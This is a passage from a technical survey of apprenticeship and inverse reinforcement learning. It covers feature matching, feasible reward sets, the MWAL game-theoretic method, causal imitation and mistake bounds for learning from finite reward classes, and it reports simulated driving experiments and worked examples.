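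The experiment compared the feature-matching learner with three simpler learners. The first used behaviour cloning and acted randomly in cells that didn't appear in the demonstrations. The other two applied a single rule throughout each block. One always took the expert's most common action in that block, and the other chose each action as often as the expert had. Averaged over 20 random grids, the feature-matching learner came close to the expert's value after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the others needed. The learners with one rule per block never reached the expert's value, because no such rule can reproduce the expert's policy. The feature-matching learner needed even fewer demonstrations when it was told which blocks carried rewards, but not how large the rewards were.

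Two features of the experimental design favor the method. The method planned with the exact dynamics, which the three simpler learners did not use, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of knowing the reward class from the benefit of knowing the dynamics. The reported score also came from the best policy in the final collection, and a user without access to the true reward would have to find that policy by inspection.

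The second experiment used a motorway simulator in which the learner's car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, and could avoid collisions only by changing lane or leaving the road. There were 15 features, five for the car's lateral position and ten for its distance to the nearest car in its lane. One author demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes. The algorithm ran for 30 iterations per style, whereas the exact form of the iteration bound gives about 11,000 iterations for 15 features and a distance of 0.1T. The researchers then chose a policy for each style by inspection.

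| Style | Time in collision, demonstrated | Time in collision, learned | Time in right lane, demonstrated | Time in right lane, learned | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | 59.8% | 60.4% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 47.0% | 57.6% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | 70.6% | 74.5% | −0.106 |
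| Off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 29.1% | 26.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.009 |

Nobody had specified a true reward for these styles, so Abbeel and Ng could not report a value gap. They judged that the learned policies reproduced every style. The match is loosest for the second style, where the learned policy spends 10.6 percentage points more time in the right lane than the driver did. But the policy also hits cars more often than the driver did, and hitting cars was the purpose of that style, so the mismatch would not lower its value under a reward for collisions alone. The weights on collisions have the expected signs, although the theory does not guarantee this.

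### Why the learner need not recover the weights

Even a perfect record of the expert's policy leaves the reward undetermined. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and later work calls this the feasible reward set. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an explicit formula for it in tasks with H steps. A reward is feasible exactly when

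r(h, s, a) = U(h, s) − E[U(h + 1, next state)] − P(h, s, a),

where U is any function that is zero after the last step, and P is a penalty that is zero for actions the expert takes and may be any non-negative number for the rest. (Rewards must also stay between −1 and 1.) Over a run, the U terms cancel except for U at the initial state, so they add the same amount to every policy's value. Only the penalties distinguish one policy from another, and they can be as small as one likes. Setting U and P to zero gives the zero reward.

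A learner that picked one feasible reward and optimised it could therefore end up with almost any policy. Restricting the scale of the rewards does not remove the problem. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, consider only non-negative rewards that add up to 1. This excludes the zero reward, but a constant reward remains feasible and is just as uninformative. Feature matching avoids having to choose a reward, because the learner's policy has nearly the same value as the expert's under every reward in the class. It also works when the expert is suboptimal, even though the true reward is then outside the expert's feasible set.

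Estimating the whole feasible set is a much larger job. Metelli and colleagues let the learner query any state and action at any step, and each query returns a next state and the expert's action. They require every reward in the true set to be within ε of some reward in the estimated set, at every state, action and step, and the reverse. With S states and A actions, any method needs a number of queries of order at least

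(H³SA/ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S),

and sampling uniformly achieves this up to logarithms. For a grid of 16,384 states and four actions, the factor S²A alone is about a billion. Much of this cost comes from learning the dynamics, which Abbeel and Ng take as known. But with known dynamics and a deterministic expert, the learner would still have to see the expert's action in every state at every step, since each unseen action leaves some penalties undetermined.

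In a two-step example from the same paper, the estimated reward can be far from the true one even though the choice of policy hardly matters. The reward depends only on the state, as in Abbeel and Ng's class. At the first step, action a leads to state x with probability ½ + ε/4 and otherwise to state y, while action b leads to each with probability ½. The expert always takes a, which is optimal only if the reward in x is at least as high as in y. A learner that slightly misestimates the probability of x under a as ½ − ε/4 concludes that the reward in y is at least as high as in x. If the true rewards are 1 for x and −1 for y, every reward the learner considers feasible is wrong by at least 1 in one of the two states, however small ε is. Yet choosing b instead of a would lower the value by only ε/2.

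Metelli and colleagues mention two purposes that need the reward itself. One is explaining the expert's motives, and the other is training a new policy after the environment has changed, where matching the old feature expectations may no longer be possible or desirable. More varied demonstrations can narrow the set of candidate rewards. Kim and colleagues study several imperfect demonstrators, each with a known limit on how far it falls short of optimal, and keep only the rewards consistent with all of these limits. Adding demonstrators can only shrink this set, and the paper gives conditions under which it approaches the feasible set of an unobserved optimal expert.

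### Linear experts with linear rewards

Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of demonstrations has the slow rate, 1/ε². Adding an assumption about the expert's policy can improve this rate. *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) studies a linear-expert setting, where every state-action pair has d known features at each step and the expert takes the action with the highest weighted sum of features. The weights are unknown and may differ from step to step. In this setting, behaviour cloning has a gap of order dH²/N after N demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors, for any reward between 0 and 1.

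To improve on H², they assume that the learner also knows the dynamics and that the reward is linear in known features, and extend MIMIC-MD, which simulates the expert in the states that the recordings contain. A linear expert reveals more than its actions in those states. If there are two actions, each recorded choice rules out all the weight vectors that would have led to the other action, and the learner can be certain of the expert's action wherever all the remaining vectors agree, including in states it has never seen. Let q be the probability that the expert is in a state where they disagree, averaged over the steps. The learner needs the recordings only for the feature expectations of runs that pass through such states, and the gap is of order

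H^1.5 · √(dq/N).

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, for two actions and features distributed uniformly over a sphere, q is of order d^1.5/N, up to logarithms, which makes the gap H^1.5·d^1.25/N. They conjecture that the same holds more generally.

*Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* proves this rate for any number of actions under a different condition, called bounded density. The learner estimates the expert's weights with an error of order d/N. It uses this estimate in states where the best action beats the others by a clear margin. The probability that the margin is too small is at most of order √d times the error, which again gives d^1.5/N. Both steps rely on the bounded-density condition, which requires the differences between the best action's features and those of an alternative to occur in every direction they could take, with a density that is nowhere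 close to zero or very large. This is weaker than requiring a uniform distribution but still demanding. For example, a task with finitely many states and actions does not satisfy it, because finitely many differences have no density.

| Assumptions | Method | Gap, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Linear expert | Behaviour cloning | dH²/N |
| Linear expert with the same weights at every step | Behaviour cloning on whole runs | dH/N |
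| Linear reward, known dynamics | Matching recorded feature expectations | H√(d/N) |
| Linear expert and reward, known dynamics, bounded density | Replay estimation | H^1.5·d^1.25/N |

With the additional knowledge, the bound in the last row is smaller than the one in the first once H exceeds about √d, or ten steps for 100 features. Growth with H^1.5 is the best possible in general, because the lower bound for three-state tasks with known dynamics applies to any method that has to cover those tasks. But if the expert uses the same weights at every step, the second row gives a smaller bound than the last for every d and H, and it requires neither a linear reward nor any knowledge of the dynamics.

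## Linear rewards whose weights have known signs

A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations does about as well as the expert under every linear reward, and therefore also about as badly. If the expert hits other cars, so will the learner. An engineer who lists the features of good driving usually knows enough to avoid this. Collisions are plainly bad and staying on the road is plainly good, even if nobody can say how much each matters. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), turned this knowledge into a narrower reward class. The engineer defines every feature so that more of it is better, for example with a collision feature that is higher when the car is not touching another. The true reward is then

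r*(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s), with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + wₖ = 1.

The features lie between −1 and 1, and the learner still does not know the weights.

### A game between a policy and a weight vector

Under weights w, a policy π gains

Σ wᵢ [μᵢ(π) − μᵢ(expert)]

on the expert. This is the value gap with its sign reversed. Since the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the gain is a weighted average of the k differences in feature expectations. It is smallest when all the weight is on the feature where the policy gains least. Syed and Schapire look for the policy that makes this smallest difference as large as possible:

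v* = max over π of min over i of [μᵢ(π) − μᵢ(expert)].

They treat this as a zero-sum game in which the learner chooses a mixture of policies and an opponent chooses the weights. The value of the game is v*, so a learner that plays optimally gains at least v* whatever the true weights are.

The value is never negative, because the learner could play the expert's policy, which gains zero under all weights. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) gives this short argument. The original proof is longer because it allows the learner only mixtures of deterministic policies, while the expert may randomise. That proof uses von Neumann's minimax theorem, which implies that the value stays the same if the opponent must choose the weights first. The learner then faces a known reward, for which some deterministic policy is optimal and therefore does at least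 as well as the expert.

The value is positive when some policy or mixture beats the expert on every feature. Suppose the features are speed and distance from other cars, and the expert's feature expectations, averaged per step, are (0.5, 0.5). A brisk policy achieves (0.7, 0.6). If the weight on speed is w, its gain is

0.2w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.1w,

which is at least 0.1 for any w between 0 and 1. The learner can be certain of beating the expert without knowing what the passengers value more. Mixing can increase the guarantee. A cautious policy with (0.4, 0.8) guarantees nothing by itself, since it is slower than the expert, but a mixture that is brisk in 80 per cent of runs and cautious in the rest achieves (0.64, 0.64). It gains 0.14 under any weights, and no other mixture of these policies guarantees more.

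All this depends on knowing the signs of the weights. If some passengers might dislike speed, or prefer to follow other cars closely, the corresponding weights may be negative, and the brisk policy is no longer a safe choice.

| Weight on speed | Weight on distance | Gain of the brisk policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.1 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.2 |

With both signs unknown, the brisk policy could be 0.2 worse than the expert. Any policy whose feature expectations differ from the expert's does worse than the expert under some reward in the class, so only matching them guarantees no loss. Syed and Schapire express this case in their framework by listing each feature twice, once with its sign reversed, and adding a feature that is always zero. This forces v* to zero, and the algorithm goes back to mimicking the expert.

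A single feature of unknown sign makes v* zero, because no policy can exceed the expert both on a feature and on its negative. The known signs are still useful. Suppose the learner knows that distance is good but not whether speed is. A mixture that is brisk in a third of runs and cautious in the rest has the expert's speed, 0.5, and a distance score of 0.73. It is never worse than the expert and is better whenever distance has any weight.

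### Multiplicative weights over features

A linear program (the maximisation of a linear function under linear constraints) can in principle solve any zero-sum game with finitely many choices, but a task with S states and A actions has A^S deterministic policies, far too many to list. Syed and Schapire instead use a method that Freund and Schapire had developed for very large games, which keeps one weight per feature without listing the policies. As before, T = 1/(1 − γ) is the largest total a feature can reach in a run. The algorithm, called MWAL, runs for n iterations as follows.

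1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging over the recordings, and give every feature the same weight, 1/k.
2. Find the best policy for the reward with the current weights.
3. Compute that policy's feature expectations.
4. For each feature, rescale the policy's lead over the expert to a number between 0 and 1, gᵢ = [(μᵢ(π) − μᵢ(expert))/T + 2]/4.
5. Multiply each weight by β raised to the power gᵢ, where β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k/n)), and divide by the total so that the weights again add up to 1.
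6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are n policies, and return the mixture that draws each of them with probability 1/n.

Since β is below 1, a feature on which the current policy is far ahead of the expert loses weight relative to the others. In the driving example, the algorithm begins with equal weights and picks the brisk policy, which is better as long as the weight on speed is above 0.4. The brisk policy leads by 0.1 more on speed than on distance, so the weight on speed falls. Once it is below 0.4, the algorithm picks the cautious policy. That policy leads by 0.4 more on distance than on speed, so one cautious iteration undoes four brisk ones. Over many iterations the algorithm therefore picks the brisk policy about 80 per cent of the time, which is the best mixture.

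The general proof follows the same logic. In every iteration, the chosen policy leads the expert by at least v* under the current weights, because the learner picks it after seeing them. The average lead over the iterations is therefore at least v*. Freund and Schapire's analysis shows that the opponent could have lowered this average by at most order T√(ln k/n) by putting all the weight on one feature throughout. So the mixture's lead over the expert is at least v* minus an error of this order on every feature, and also on any weighted average of features.

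The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(learner, r*) ≥ V(expert, r*) + v* − ε.

If planning is exact and the recordings are long enough, Syed and Schapire's theorem asks for about

40T² ln(k)/ε² iterations and 18T² ln(2k/δ)/ε² demonstrations.

MWAL's bound on the number of iterations grows with the logarithm of k, whereas Abbeel and Ng's grows slightly faster than k itself. For an error of 0.1T, both bounds are about 11,000 with 15 features, but with 1,000 features they are about 28,000 and more than a million. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) attributes the improvement to the analysis of the multiplicative-weights method. The two algorithms also differ in which player responds optimally in each round. In MWAL, the learner picks the best policy for weights that change gradually, while in the projection algorithm, the opponent picks the worst weights for the current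 mixture. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) shows that a small modification of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm makes its iteration count grow with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε², so MWAL is not the fastest method in every respect.

For 64 features, an error of 0.1T and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 14,000 demonstrations, compared with 100,000 in Abbeel and Ng's. Syed and Schapire do not count this as an advantage of their algorithm, because they believe the same analysis applies to the projection algorithm. Knowing the signs does not save many demonstrations either. Listing every feature with both signs doubles k, which adds only ln 2 to the logarithm and increases the number of demonstrations here by about 9 per cent.

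Knowing the signs lets the learner aim to beat the expert by a margin v*, so it does worse than the expert only if estimation error exceeds v*. If v* is 0.1T, then 14,000 demonstrations are enough for a value gap of zero or less. Without the margin, the bound on the gap approaches zero only as the number of demonstrations goes to infinity.

The demonstrations bound has the slow rate. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a fast rate for linear rewards, but for a different method and measure of error. Its learner fits a reward whose optimal policy, with a bonus for randomness, resembles the expert's. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far two distributions differ, between the expert's runs and the learner's. It falls as 1/N towards the lowest level the reward class allows. Even if that level is zero, the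 usual conversion to a value gap takes a square root, which brings back the slow rate for an expert that randomises.

MWAL can also run without demonstrations. It then sets the expert's feature expectations to zero, which turns the game into a search for the policy with the highest value under the least favourable weights. Joshi and colleagues observe that the version with demonstrations also applies to one-step tasks with a finite reward class, where each candidate reward serves as a feature.

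### Learning from bad drivers

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with the projection algorithm in a simulation of a three-lane motorway with random traffic. They used three features. The collision feature was 0 during contact with another car and ½ otherwise, the off-road feature was 0 on the grass and ½ otherwise, and the speed feature was ½, ¾ or 1 for the three available speeds. One expert always drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

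| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection algorithm, fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection algorithm, bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection algorithm reproduced both experts' faults. MWAL improved on the bad expert in all three features, as the theory predicts when v* is positive. The fast expert already drives at top speed, which no policy can exceed, so v* is zero and the theorem guarantees only that the learner will do no worse. MWAL still halved the collisions, which is an improvement if collisions matter but goes beyond the guarantee.

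The learner without an expert had no collisions, while the learner that watched the fast expert had one every two seconds. A learner that must do at least as well as the fast expert under every weighting must also do so when only speed counts, so it has to drive at top speed. For passengers who care mostly about collisions, the learner without demonstrations did better here. The test favours assuming known signs, because both experts drive badly in ways that the three features describe directly.

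### The linear-programming version

Syed, Bowling and Schapire found a way to write the game as a linear program of manageable size. It chooses occupancy measures instead of policies. The unknowns are x(s, a), the expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair, and a number B. The program maximises B under two sets of constraints:

- For every feature, the total that x earns exceeds the expert's by at least B.
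- For every state, the visits in x equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the expected arrivals from other visits.

The second set ensures that some policy produces these visits. The largest possible B is v*, and dividing x(s, a) by its sum over all actions gives the policy. The result is one ordinary policy, whereas MWAL returns a mixture of thousands. The same division turns any mixture into a single policy with the same value, so Abbeel and Ng's algorithms could use it too.

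Syed and colleagues also treat the number of features as a measure of the learner's ignorance. With one feature, the learner knows the reward, and the task is ordinary planning. At the other extreme, each state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 at that pair and 0 elsewhere. All policies make the same total number of visits, so none can visit every pair more often than the expert does. The value of the game is then zero, and only the expert's exact occupancy measure attains it, so knowing that all the weights are non-negative doesn't help the learner.

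In gridworlds like Abbeel and Ng's, the linear program found a policy with 95 per cent of the expert's value much faster than MWAL did. On a 48 by 48 grid with a feature for every cell, it took 11 seconds, and the fastest version of MWAL took 1,128. On the largest grid, 256 by 256 with 64 features, the times were 589 and 1,470 seconds.

The faster algorithm had a drawback when the expert was not optimal. In a second driving test, each of three experts was optimal for one feature and mediocre on the others. Both algorithms matched the expert when only its best feature counted. The researchers then drew 10,000 sets of weights at random and averaged the values.

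| Expert is best at | Expert's value | Linear program | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

The two algorithms have the same guarantee, so the theory does not explain why MWAL did better. Each expert is unbeatable on one feature, which makes v* zero. Many policies achieve that value but differ widely on the other two features, and Syed and colleagues suggest that the linear program chooses poorly among them.

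Both algorithms plan with known dynamics, but Syed and Schapire sketch a way to estimate the dynamics from the demonstrations instead. Their method uses the estimate for state-action pairs that the expert visits often, and assumes that every other action leads to a dead end. The number of demonstrations needed then grows roughly with S³A/ε³, so the bound is no longer independent of the number of states. The learner also cannot discover improvements that depend on actions the expert rarely took.

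### When the expert sees more than the learner

Everything so far assumes that the recordings contain what the expert reacted to. In *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) study how much it helps to know about the reward when the recordings leave some of this information out.

In the first example, nothing is hidden from the learner. The traffic z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the driver either accelerates (x = 1) or does not (x = 0), and the reward is 1 if x differs from z and 0 otherwise. An expert who accelerates at random earns 0.5 on average. The learner knows that the reward has the form αx + βz − γxz, where 0 < α < γ and γ is a weight, not a discount factor. Accelerating adds α when z = 0 and subtracts γ − α when z = 1. Every reward in the class therefore favours accelerating when z = 0 and not accelerating when z = 1,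 so the learner can earn 1 without knowing α, β or γ.

In their next example, the expert hears a car horn that a drone filming from above does not record. The reward is 1 exactly when the driver's action matches the horn, which means accelerating if it sounds and holding back if it doesn't, so the expert always earns 1. The visible traffic depends on both the horn and the wind, but alone it gives no information about the horn. In the recordings, every combination of traffic and action has an average reward of 1. A learner that takes this average for the true reward function concludes that all actions are equally good, but any policy based only on the visible traffic earns just 0.5.

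The knowledge of the reward that made the learner better than the expert in the first example is thus no help here, because the average reward after an action in the recordings is not what the learner would earn by taking it. Ruan and colleagues prove that the game still gives a valid guarantee under these conditions:

- The learner knows the causal diagram, a graph that shows which quantities influence which others and where hidden common causes may exist.
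- The learner restricts its policy to inputs for which the recordings would determine the value of every such policy, if only they included the rewards. Ruan and colleagues give an algorithm that finds suitable sets of inputs. Sometimes the learner has to ignore information that it can see.
- The reward class contains the true average reward, as a function of the recorded quantities that the value formula uses.
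- The solution of the game shows a worst-case value gap of zero or less.

The last condition holds automatically in Syed and Schapire's setting, where the learner can always use the expert's policy. Here the expert's policy may depend on something the learner cannot see, so the learner has to solve the game to check whether the condition holds. If the worst-case gap is negative, the learner is certain to beat the expert.

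For linear rewards with non-negative weights that add up to 1, Ruan and colleagues ran MWAL with occupancy measures corrected for the hidden causes. In their constructed test task, the average reward rises with each of two yes-or-no actions, and the expert takes one action 75 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent of the time. The expert scored 0.75, as did a version of behaviour cloning that uses the causal diagram. The corrected MWAL scored 0.98, and the uncorrected one 0.72.

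Another experiment separates the benefit of the causal diagram from that of knowing about the reward. It uses speeds and accelerations from drone recordings of German motorways, with a reward and hidden variables that the researchers constructed. The expert earned a reward of 0.48, while behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning without the diagram both earned 0.38. Inverse reinforcement learning earned 0.49 with the diagram, and 0.62 when the learner also knew that the average reward is monotonic in the car's own speed and in the speed of the car in front. Ruan and colleagues added this knowledge as a term in the training objective rather than restricting the reward class, so their theorem does not guarantee the improvement to 0.62.

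## One-step tasks with a finite class of rewards

Syed and Schapire's learner must do at least as well as the expert on every listed feature. A designer may instead have several complete candidate rewards, such as different marking schemes for the same exam, without knowing which one the examiners will use. Joshi and colleagues study this case for one-step tasks such as question answering. Their main example is supervised fine-tuning, where developers train a language model on questions paired with good answers.

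In the simplest version, every candidate reward gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to any other. Each reward then works like an answer key, which may allow many answers to the same question. If every question has at least one correct answer, an optimal expert is one that always gives a correct answer.

### Assumptions about the reward and about the expert

Joshi and colleagues compare reward realizability for a finite class R with policy realizability for a finite class Π. In both cases, the value gap must be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for any distribution of questions. This must hold for every reward in R and any expert under reward realizability, and for every expert in Π and any reward between 0 and 1 under policy realizability.

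For a mathematics exam, Joshi and colleagues consider reward realizability easier to justify than policy realizability. It requires only a model of what makes a solution correct, while policy realizability requires a model of how particular students write their solutions.

They also prove that reward realizability is the weaker assumption when the expert is optimal. Any method that works with finite reward classes also works with policy classes of the same size. For each policy in Π, the proof defines a reward that is 1 for every answer the policy might give and 0 for all others. These rewards form a class with at most as many members as Π, and the learner runs its reward-class method on that class.

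The true reward may not be in this artificial class, but the reward made from the expert's own policy is, and the expert always earns 1 under it. The method therefore returns a policy that earns at least 1 − ε under that reward, which means that at least 1 − ε of the time it gives an answer the expert might have given. If the expert is optimal, all of these answers have the highest possible true reward. The learner loses at most 1 on any other answer, so its gap under the true reward is at most ε.

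Replacing each reward with its optimal policies makes the class much larger. Suppose one answer key lists two correct answers to each of 1,000 questions. For each question, an optimal expert could always give the first answer, always give the second, or choose between them with equal probability. That makes 3^1000 policies, not counting those that choose with unequal probabilities. The natural logarithm of this number is about 1,100. It grows in proportion to the number of questions, and so does the number of demonstrations that the log-loss guarantee requires.

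The proof depends on the expert being optimal. Suppose an expert gives the correct answer 90 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. The artificial reward is 1 for both answers. A learner that always gives that wrong answer would have a perfect score under the artificial reward but a true value of 0.

### How maximum likelihood fails

Supervised fine-tuning usually uses maximum likelihood, which is behaviour cloning with log loss. This method requires a class of policies to choose from. A learner that knows only a reward class has to construct a policy class, and Joshi and colleagues show that two natural constructions fail.

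One construction includes every policy that always gives correct answers according to some key in R. Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and R contains two keys. The first key allows only 0 for every question, and the second allows both answers. The first key is the true one, so the expert always answers 0.

The policy that answers 0 to every question in the demonstrations and 1 to every other question belongs to the class, because the key that allows both answers allows everything this policy does. It gives every demonstrated answer probability 1, so no policy has a higher likelihood. With 1,000 demonstrations and 100,000 equally likely questions, it is right on at most 1 per cent of questions, while the expert is always right.

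The policy that always answers 0 has the same likelihood and never makes a mistake, so likelihood cannot distinguish a perfect policy from a nearly useless one. The example does not show that training would find the useless policy. A neural network trained only on zeros would probably also answer 0 to new questions, but the likelihood guarantee does not explain why.

The other construction has one policy for each key, which chooses uniformly among the answers that the key allows, so there are no more policies than keys. It can fail on a single question, even without a tie. Suppose key A allows an answer y and 99 others, while key B allows y and 100 others, none of which A allows. Key B is the true key, and the expert always answers y.

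The policy for key A answers y with probability 1/100, and the policy for key B with probability 1/101. Maximum likelihood picks the policy for key A, which is right only 1 per cent of the time. More demonstrations make this worse, because after 1,000 of them the recordings are about 21,000 times more probable under key A's policy than under key B's.

This failure occurs because the class doesn't contain the expert's policy. If the expert chose evenly among the correct answers, policy realizability would hold, and the number of demonstrations needed would be of order ln|R|/ε. Without that condition, Joshi and colleagues can prove only that the learned policy has some overlap with the correct answers. Let κ be the largest number of answers that any key allows for one question. After (log|R| + log(1/δ))/ε demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy gives some correct answer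 with probability at least 1/κ on all but a fraction ε of questions. For essays, κ grows exponentially with length, so the guaranteed probability of a correct answer is close to zero.

### Matching value without matching behaviour

As an extreme case, suppose R contains only one reward, which gives 1 to every answer to every question. The learner can then match the expert's value without any demonstrations, but it may be unable to clone the expert's behaviour however many it sees.

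Suppose there are 2N equally likely questions with two possible answers each, and the expert has fixed one answer to each by tossing a coin. N demonstrations cover at most half of the questions. On each of the others, the learner's total variation distance from the expert is ½ on average over the coin tosses, whatever the learner does. Its average distance over all questions is therefore at least ¼. This construction works for every N, so no fixed number of demonstrations is enough for every distribution of questions.

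A method that works for every finite reward class therefore cannot rely on cloning the expert or on identifying the true reward. In the example with answers 0 and 1, an expert that always answers 0 is optimal under both keys, so no amount of data can show which key is true.

A possible objection is that behaviour sometimes matters for its own sake. On a question without a consensus, the spread of the experts' answers is informative, and a learner that always gives the same answer loses that information. Joshi and colleagues reply that a model should describe the uncertainty in its answer rather than reproduce the spread by answering at random. The reward class must then contain a reward that scores such answers highly.

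### The majority rule

To find a method that works, Joshi and colleagues consider a setting where, in each round, the learner answers one question and then sees the expert's answer. For now, the expert is always correct. The learner never finds out whether its own answer was correct, because the expert's answer may be one of many correct ones.

A simple approach is to discard every key that disallows any answer the expert has given, then give the answer that the largest number of remaining keys allow. This majority rule makes at most |R| − 1 mistakes. If all the remaining keys have an allowed answer in common, the rule picks such an answer and is right, since the true key is among them. If they don't, any answer the expert gives eliminates at least one key. So each mistake leads to the removal of at least one key, and the true key always remains.

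The number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the size of the class. One example has 500 questions, each with possible answers 0 and 1, and a class of 1,001 keys. The true key allows only 1 for every question. The other 1,000 keys form 500 pairs, one for each question. Both keys in a pair allow only 0 for that question and either answer for all the others.

When a question first comes up, every remaining key except the true one allows 0, and every remaining key except two allows 1. The rule answers 0, which is wrong. The expert then answers 1, which eliminates only that question's pair of keys. This happens on all 500 questions. The rule is therefore unsuitable for large classes. If the keys come from a neural network, their number grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and the number of mistakes may too.

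Majority voting does much better when each question has exactly one correct answer. The expert's answer then eliminates every candidate reward with a different answer. Whenever the majority is wrong, this removes at least half of the remaining candidates, so the rule makes at most log₂|R| mistakes. When a question has several correct answers, a candidate can accept both the learner's wrong answer and the expert's correct one, so the expert's answer doesn't eliminate that candidate.

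### The weight-update rule

Joshi and colleagues solve this problem by giving each key a weight, which starts at 1. In each round, the learner gives the answer for which the keys that allow it have the largest total weight. After seeing the expert's answer, it updates every key as follows:

- If the key does not allow the expert's answer, its weight becomes zero.
- If the key allows both the expert's answer and the learner's, its weight stays the same.
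- If the key allows the expert's answer but not the learner's, its weight doubles.

The learner doubles the weight of the keys that don't allow its answer, even though it does not know whether the answer was wrong. If the true key is among them, the answer was wrong, and those keys should have more influence next time. If the answer was correct, the learner has doubled the weight of some false keys, but the proof below shows that this does no lasting harm.

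Four keys and three questions are enough to show the rule at work. The table lists the answers that each key allows.

| Key | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expert answers 1 every time. Suppose the learner answers 0 if there is a tie.

| Round | Weights of A, B, C, D before | Weight for answer 0 | Weight for answer 1 | Learner's answer | Weights after |
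|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 (wrong) | 2, 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2, 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first round, key D's weight becomes zero because it doesn't allow the expert's answer. Keys B and C allow both answers, so their weights stay at 1. Key A allows only the expert's answer, so its weight doubles, which decides the next two rounds in favour of the correct answer. The majority rule would face a tie in every round and make three mistakes, the most it can make with four keys.

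The rule never makes more than log₂|R| mistakes, whatever the questions and in whatever order they arrive. The proof has two steps.

The total weight never increases. Only the keys that allow the expert's answer but not the learner's gain weight, and their total weight doubles. Keys that allow the learner's answer but not the expert's lose all their weight. The learner chose its answer because the keys allowing it had at least as much total weight as those allowing the expert's. Keys that allow both answers count equally on each side, so the weight lost is at least as large as the weight gained.

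The weight of the true key, on the other hand, can only grow. It allows every answer the expert gives, so its weight never becomes zero, and it doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes it is 2^M. It cannot exceed the total weight, which started at |R|, so

2^M ≤ |R|, and therefore M ≤ log₂|R|.

For a million keys, this means at most 19 mistakes. In the example with 1,001 keys, the weight-update rule makes at most two mistakes, while the majority rule makes 500. After two mistakes, the true key has a weight of 4, which outweighs the two keys that favour 0 on each new question.

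No rule can guarantee fewer than log₂|R| mistakes for every class R. Suppose there are q questions with two answers each, and R contains every key that allows exactly one answer to each question. R then has 2^q keys, so log₂|R| = q. The expert's answer to one question gives no information about the next, so a learner may be wrong on all q. A reward class helps a learner with new questions only if its keys connect the answers to different questions, as a marking scheme does.

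### From mistakes to demonstrations

The mistake bound also implies a guarantee for a learner that has N recordings and then answers new questions from the same distribution. The learner goes through the recordings once, saving its current policy before each one. It answers each new question using one of the N saved policies, chosen at random.

Each saved policy depends only on earlier recordings, so its chance of a mistake in its own round equals its error rate on new questions. Their average error rate is therefore the expected number of mistakes divided by N, which is at most log₂|R|/N. For a million keys, about 400 demonstrations bring this bound down to 0.05.

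Joshi and colleagues prove a stronger statement, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ and also covers rewards that take values between 0 and 1. If the expert is optimal, a milder version of the update gives a gap of at most

[16 ln|R| + 12 ln(2/δ)] / N.

For a million rewards, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is about 265, so the learner needs about 5,300 demonstrations. For a billion rewards, it needs about 7,500. The bound does not depend on the number of questions, the number of possible answers to each, or how many of those answers are correct.

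The expert also doesn't have to follow a fixed policy. Several people with different habits could take turns answering, and their answers could even depend on earlier ones, as long as every answer is optimal and the questions are drawn independently.

When the expert is not optimal, a single bad answer could reduce the weight of the true reward to zero, so the learner has to be more cautious. Define the shortfall of an answer under a reward r as the highest reward available for that question minus the reward of the answer. With a step size η between 0 and 1, the new weight of r is the old weight multiplied by

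(1 + η)^(shortfall of the learner's answer) · (1 − η)^(shortfall of the expert's answer).

With η = 1 and rewards of 0 or 1, this is the original rule. For η up to ½, the learner's total shortfall under any reward in the class is at most

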